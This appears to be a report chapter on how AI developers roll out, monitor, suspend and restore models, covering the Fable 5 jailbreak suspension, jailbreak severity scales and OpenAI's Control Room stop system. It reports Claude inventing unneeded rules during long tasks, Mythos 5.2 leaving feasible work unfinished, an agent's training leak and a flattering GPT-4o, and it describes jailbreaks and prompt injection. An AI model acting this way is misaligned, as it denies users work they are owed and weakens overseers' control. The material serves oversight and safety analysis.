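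About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users fared much worse than others.

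Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests and canary groups. The benchmarks did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance variation. On a test of 500 randomly chosen tasks that a model passes 70% of the time, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of the tasks would lower the score by only 0.6 points.

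The investigation was also slow because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates the end of the incident to 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, since tests run elsewhere can't detect a routing fault.

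### What companies changed in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic had to explain another decline in quality, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, none of which affected the API:

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the answers less intelligent |
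| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A fault repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing its work |
| Instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one of the company's tests |

The deletion fault got past several code reviews, automated tests and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) cites an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had shifted from investigating code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported.

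Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to remove lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. Any change that might make the model less intelligent will get a soak period and a gradual rollout.

OpenAI moved its own staff to the public Codex setup in October 2025, but that didn't expose every fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a security change in the 1 October 2025 Codex release that caused problems for 99 days, until he reported it on 8 January 2026. He says the fault occurred only in release builds on computers with certain settings, and gave no obvious error message. This is his account of his own discovery, though he links to the public bug report and the fix.

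After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI noticed a slow increase in how often its models mentioned goblins and gremlins. Its post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces the habit to a training reward for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and training on the models' own output may have reinforced it.

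OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

A developer that compares each version only with the one before can miss gradual drift. If a behavior becomes 20% more common with each version and the alarm goes off at a 25% increase, the behavior will be about 2.5 times as common after five versions without triggering the alarm. A comparison with a fixed older version would catch it.

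However, comparing a new model only with an older version can hide a recent decline. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its score on the harder questions in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI disclosed these results and still released the update. It may have judged the change in style worth the decline, but Infobae mentions no limit on how far scores could fall before OpenAI would have withheld the update.

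### Harms that a rollout misses

A staged rollout gives almost no information about very rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 10 million requests, a developer needs 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would reach that number in three days at full traffic, but would need 300 days at 1%. The developer has to rely on pre-release tests and other safeguards against harms this rare.

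A rollout can miss harms that develop slowly, however many users it includes. If a lonely user becomes dependent on a chatbot after three weeks of daily conversation, a two-day rollout ends before the harm appears. To detect such harms, the developer can keep a small random group on the old version for a month or more and compare it with everyone else, though it then has to run both versions for longer.

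Some faults appear only in long tasks. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself during long tasks and keeps following them when they no longer help. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company is working on a fix and, in the meantime, advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. A team that compares single answers would probably miss this fault, because each cautious step can look reasonable.

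Tests of complete tasks reveal more. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 on open-ended research. In 63% of medium-difficulty sessions, the model stopped without running the experiment. In repeated coding tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. According to iXBT, Anthropic briefly used hidden measures in June to make Fable 5 less helpful for building rival models, and estimates that they affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An accidental fault of the same size would be very hard to find.

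In a 1% rollout of the imagined service, such a fault would affect 30 of 100,000 requests a day. If users normally complain about 1% of answers, the team expects about 1,000 complaints a day, and chance typically moves that number by about 30. Even if all 30 affected users complained, the increase wouldn't stand out in the total. The increase would be obvious if the team separately counted complaints from people who build language models. But a team that checks 100 groups with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each should expect about five false alarms, so it has to confirm any finding with new data.

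### One model on several cloud platforms

A model bought through a cloud company may run on different software and hardware under the same name. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of processor and aims for the same quality on all three. But in 2025, its routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, far below the 16% peak. The other two faults didn't affect these platforms. The repair reached Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock two days later.

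A fault can also occur at only one reseller, and a developer that looks at total traffic may miss it. Suppose 5% of the imagined service's requests come through one cloud platform. A 1% rollout gives the team only 5,000 requests a day from that platform, so collecting 30,000 takes six days. The team should evaluate each platform separately and roll out to a larger share of requests on the small ones. Customers can run their own check by sending the same questions to each platform every day and comparing the answers.

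### When an old version retires

Developers eventually withdraw old versions, so the remaining users must move to a model they may never have tested. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail after that, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. On 23 November 2026, it told customers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's service set their own dates, so a company that uses several platforms may lose the same model on different days.

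A company that built a product on Opus 4.5 chose its prompts and filters to suit that model, so it now needs to roll out the replacement in stages. If it handles 2,000 requests a day and sends copies of them all to the replacement, it will have tested 30,000 requests after 15 days. That leaves about six weeks to fix problems and switch users gradually. A company that waits until New Year has three weeks to test the replacement, fix problems and switch users.

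ChatGPT subscribers have had less notice. OpenAI announced in late November that it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), the company generally retires models "two generations back", which frees computing power for newer ones. Some users objected, including one who called GPT-5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research. That is one person's opinion, but OpenAI did add filters to GPT-6.2 for some cybersecurity requests.

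Keeping old versions available also has a drawback, because their users miss safety improvements. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol protects teenagers better in conversations about subjects such as disordered eating and emotional reliance. But once a model is retired, researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

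Retiring one model can also affect the safeguards of another that stays in service. Claude Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic may retire on or after 28 May 2027. Fable 5.2 will stay in service until at least 9 November 2027. If Anthropic retires Opus 4.8 first, it will have to choose and test another fallback model.

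## Stopping, repairing and restoring a released model

A planned retirement gives customers at least 60 days to move to another model, but an emergency withdrawal can happen within hours. Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it for every customer in response to a US government order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners |
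| Before 12 June | US officials learn that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export control directive and disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow |

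Export controls are legal limits on supplying goods or technology to foreigners. This directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The department had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS.

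The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all users, including Americans, but left its other models running.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first, to organisations that GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign partners' access.

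### Whether the bypass justified the order

Using the bypass, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic argues that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

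These tests repeated what the researchers had already obtained, so they can't show how Fable would have responded to a harder request made with the same bypass. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but it describes no tests of harder requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says the flaws were already known. That may have made them easier for any model to find. That first statement mentioned only the flaws, and Anthropic did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June.

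The government has explained its position in much less detail. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials offered only verbal evidence. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner", a description that doesn't establish how serious the problem was. CNAS also reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement, as quoted by GovConWire, doesn't explain what the danger had been or what had removed it.

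Officials had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 was new, and Anthropic's own documentation reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken it for single questions within hours and for longer agent tasks within days. A suspension could also be reversed, unlike an attack on a hospital. These reasons could justify a few days offline while government testers reproduced the bypass, but they are weaker grounds for nearly three weeks, unless the testers found something that neither side has made public.

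Anthropic also objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing new ones. It has a point. In April, the same institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would have applied to that model too.

As with access tiers, withdrawing a model protects people only if attackers can't get the same help from another one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a test of the same attacks on four frontier models found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest.

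### What the retrained classifier changed

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier to block the technique described in the Amazon report. It says the classifier does this in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, their opinion supports the model's return but doesn't explain why the government had to take it offline.

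The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested. An attacker can keep trying, so Anthropic's claim that the remaining answers lack useful detail matters more than the percentage.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the increase when Fable returned, but even a small increase would be noticeable. If the false refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would go from one interruption a week to one every working day.

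Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code. So for the requests in the Amazon report, the repair may affect which model answers more than it affects what an attacker learns, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse. The repair is more useful against harder requests of a similar kind, where Fable would help an attacker more than Opus would. It closes a gap in the safety margin that keeps attackers away from those requests.

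### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious the bypass was. In July, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that CJS was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

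Reviewers score four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

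The total gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if there is no quick repair or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. This prevents a developer from using its discretion to play down an embarrassing result.

Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

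The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since published version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores each of the four dimensions from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Two invented cases show how it works. In case A, a prompt on a public forum makes a model automatically check one old web-shop program for flaws that free scanners also find. In case B, a researcher with privileged access finds a method that makes a model discover new flaws and write malware as well as it would without safeguards, but only with constant guidance from an expert.

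| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope (breadth) | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 |

The totals are equal, but case B is clearly worse. Both scales avoid rating the cases equally by treating capability gain differently from the other scores. Under Anthropic's draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, so case A is CJS-0. The Forum uses capability gain to set both a floor and a ceiling on the rating, which keeps case A's rating low and case B's high. Case B would also become more urgent if the researcher's method leaked, because its discovery score would rise from 0 to 3.

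Anthropic says the Amazon bypass that caused the suspension offered nothing beyond existing models, so it would rate CJS-0, or informational, on the company's own scale. The government could respond that the bypass might have unlocked more than the researchers tried. Testers could settle this by experiment, but the developer has an interest in the result. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and run them against other companies' models.

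CNAS would also score a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single question, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Neither of the other scales rates depth separately. Depth could matter a lot in cybersecurity, where an attack usually takes many steps.

Adoption is at an early stage. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, describes how Anthropic applies its draft severity framework to jailbreaks that researchers report through HackerOne. OpenAI's equivalent programme for ChatGPT didn't accept jailbreaks at the time. The Forum is taking comments on its version until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

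The Forum's members are the most likely adopters. In testimony to Congress, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, are not on the list, so even adoption by every member would leave some developers uncovered.

### Who may order a stop, and how narrow it can be

A developer needs someone on duty at all hours who can act on a serious report. A sensible rule lets a single duty engineer stop a feature or model but requires the people who approved the original release to approve its return. Restarting by mistake could expose everyone to the fault again, which is worse than losing some hours of service to an unnecessary stop.

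Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But it sets no time limit for confirmation, which could take days. A developer could limit this delay with a default, such as restricting the affected feature if nobody has shown within an hour that the report is wrong.

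The stop should be as narrow as the fault allows:

| What stops | What the developer needs in advance | When it is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, such as running code | A separate switch for the feature | Users can cause the same harm another way |
| One access tier | Accurate records of who is in it | The jailbreak also works in other tiers |
| One region or group of users | A reliable check of location or identity | Users can disguise where or who they are |
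| The whole model | A tested replacement | Other models have the same fault |

The June directive targeted a group of users, but Anthropic had no check that could separate them from everyone else, so it had to stop the whole model. Such a check takes time to build, so developers have to decide before release which groups they may need to cut off. CNAS recommends that the government also match its response to the risk. The response could be a patch, broader corrections to safeguards, access for verified users only, or a complete end to public access.

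### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs, in November 2026. It works like this:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. If the model acts as an agent, the job must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
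3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The job's code can keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. Raj explains that OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research code changes often and differs from team to team. A researcher therefore can't accidentally disable the stop by writing faulty code.

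The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent approvals so that the engines don't have to check with Control Room every time. A job can continue briefly on a stored approval after someone orders a stop. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay.

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model in 35 seconds, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the count starts only when Control Room receives the order. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop September's training leak. If most of that time went on deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little of it, and a monitor that could trigger the stop itself would have saved more. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitors watching OpenAI's frontier training can now do this.

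A control in the inference engines also can't stop a model running elsewhere, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. One rule blocks every request if the service fails. When OpenAI announced Control Room, that rule covered only frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often a false alarm was the cause.

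Control Room doesn't cover public products. Separate systems take those down, and the reports on Control Room give no time limit for them. Past cases are only a rough guide to how long it takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, while Anthropic announced Fable 5's removal on the day it received the directive. Replacing a model while keeping a service running is harder than switching the model off, so a developer should time both in drills. The drills should include its cloud resellers, since stopping a model on the developer's own website may not stop it on theirs.

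### What evidence should permit a return

The decision to restore a model is a new release decision, and the team has to make it under pressure from customers who want their service back. It should require at least this evidence:

1. **The team can reproduce the fault in the old version.** Otherwise it can't know that it has repaired the right thing.
2. **The repaired version resists the original attack and its variations.** People who didn't design the repair should write the variations. By the rule for clean test runs, a 1% limit takes about 300 independent attempts without a success.
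3. **The cost to harmless users stays within a limit set beforehand.**
4. **Someone with no stake in the return has checked the result.**
5. **The team has decided what would make it stop the model again.**

Fable 5's return met some of these conditions. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with Amazon and the government, and CAISI tested the new safeguards. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts behind its 99% figure or a limit on the extra false refusals. Neither side stated in advance what evidence would end the suspension, so customers couldn't estimate how long it would last.

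OpenAI was more cautious with the long-running model that it withdrew from its own staff earlier in 2026. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's behaviour over long tasks, began monitoring whole tasks, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing. Even then, it restored only limited access. Before resuming frontier training on 1 October, OpenAI also disconnected the models from the internet, removing the route that the September agent had used.

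### What a withdrawal costs customers

In its notice of 12 June, Anthropic told customers which models were affected, why it was removing them and that other models still worked. It gave no return date, which it couldn't have known, but promised more details within 24 hours. Companies with software built on the model also need a notice to include when the change takes effect and whether requests will fail or go to another model.

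Many companies may not know how much they depend on a particular model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), recommends checking sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for the model. Some software refers to a model by an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version, so a company may be using a model that nobody there chose. A cloud company or other supplier may also keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer acts to stop this.

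The directive also created a legal risk. Letting a foreign employee use a controlled technology can count as an export even if the employee works in the United States. The law firm therefore advises companies to identify which foreign employees and contractors could access the models, and to keep records of when access ended and what replaced it.

A company that switches to another model has to test it first, which takes time. Suppose an insurer uses Fable 5 to summarise claims and won't use a replacement until its staff have checked 400 summaries. At five minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, or roughly two working days for two people. If the insurer had tested a second model beforehand, it could have switched within minutes. It would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed. That is worth the work for an essential service, but probably not for a minor use such as drafting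 birthday greetings.

A replacement from another developer protects against both a fault in one model and an order that covers the whole company, though its data rules and contract terms may differ. A replacement from the same developer protects only against the fault. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software were the hardest to help. They lost their strongest tool for at least two weeks, and the public alternatives blocked some of the same work.

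### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot stop, repair or restore their copies, because those copies run without contacting the developer. The developer can still delete the download page, change the licence for future versions and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model. Honest companies may comply, but attackers can keep and share their copies.

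A repair to an open-weight model also takes effect only where the people running the model install it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If Nvidia published a more resistant version, each company running the old one would have to install it. Most would have a reason to, because prompt injection harms the company that runs the model.

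When the fault instead lets users obtain dangerous help, attackers have a reason to keep the old version, and they could go on using it even if 99% of users installed the repaired one. The same problem limited the effect of the June directive. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and in Anthropic's tests Kimi K2.7 could already do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.
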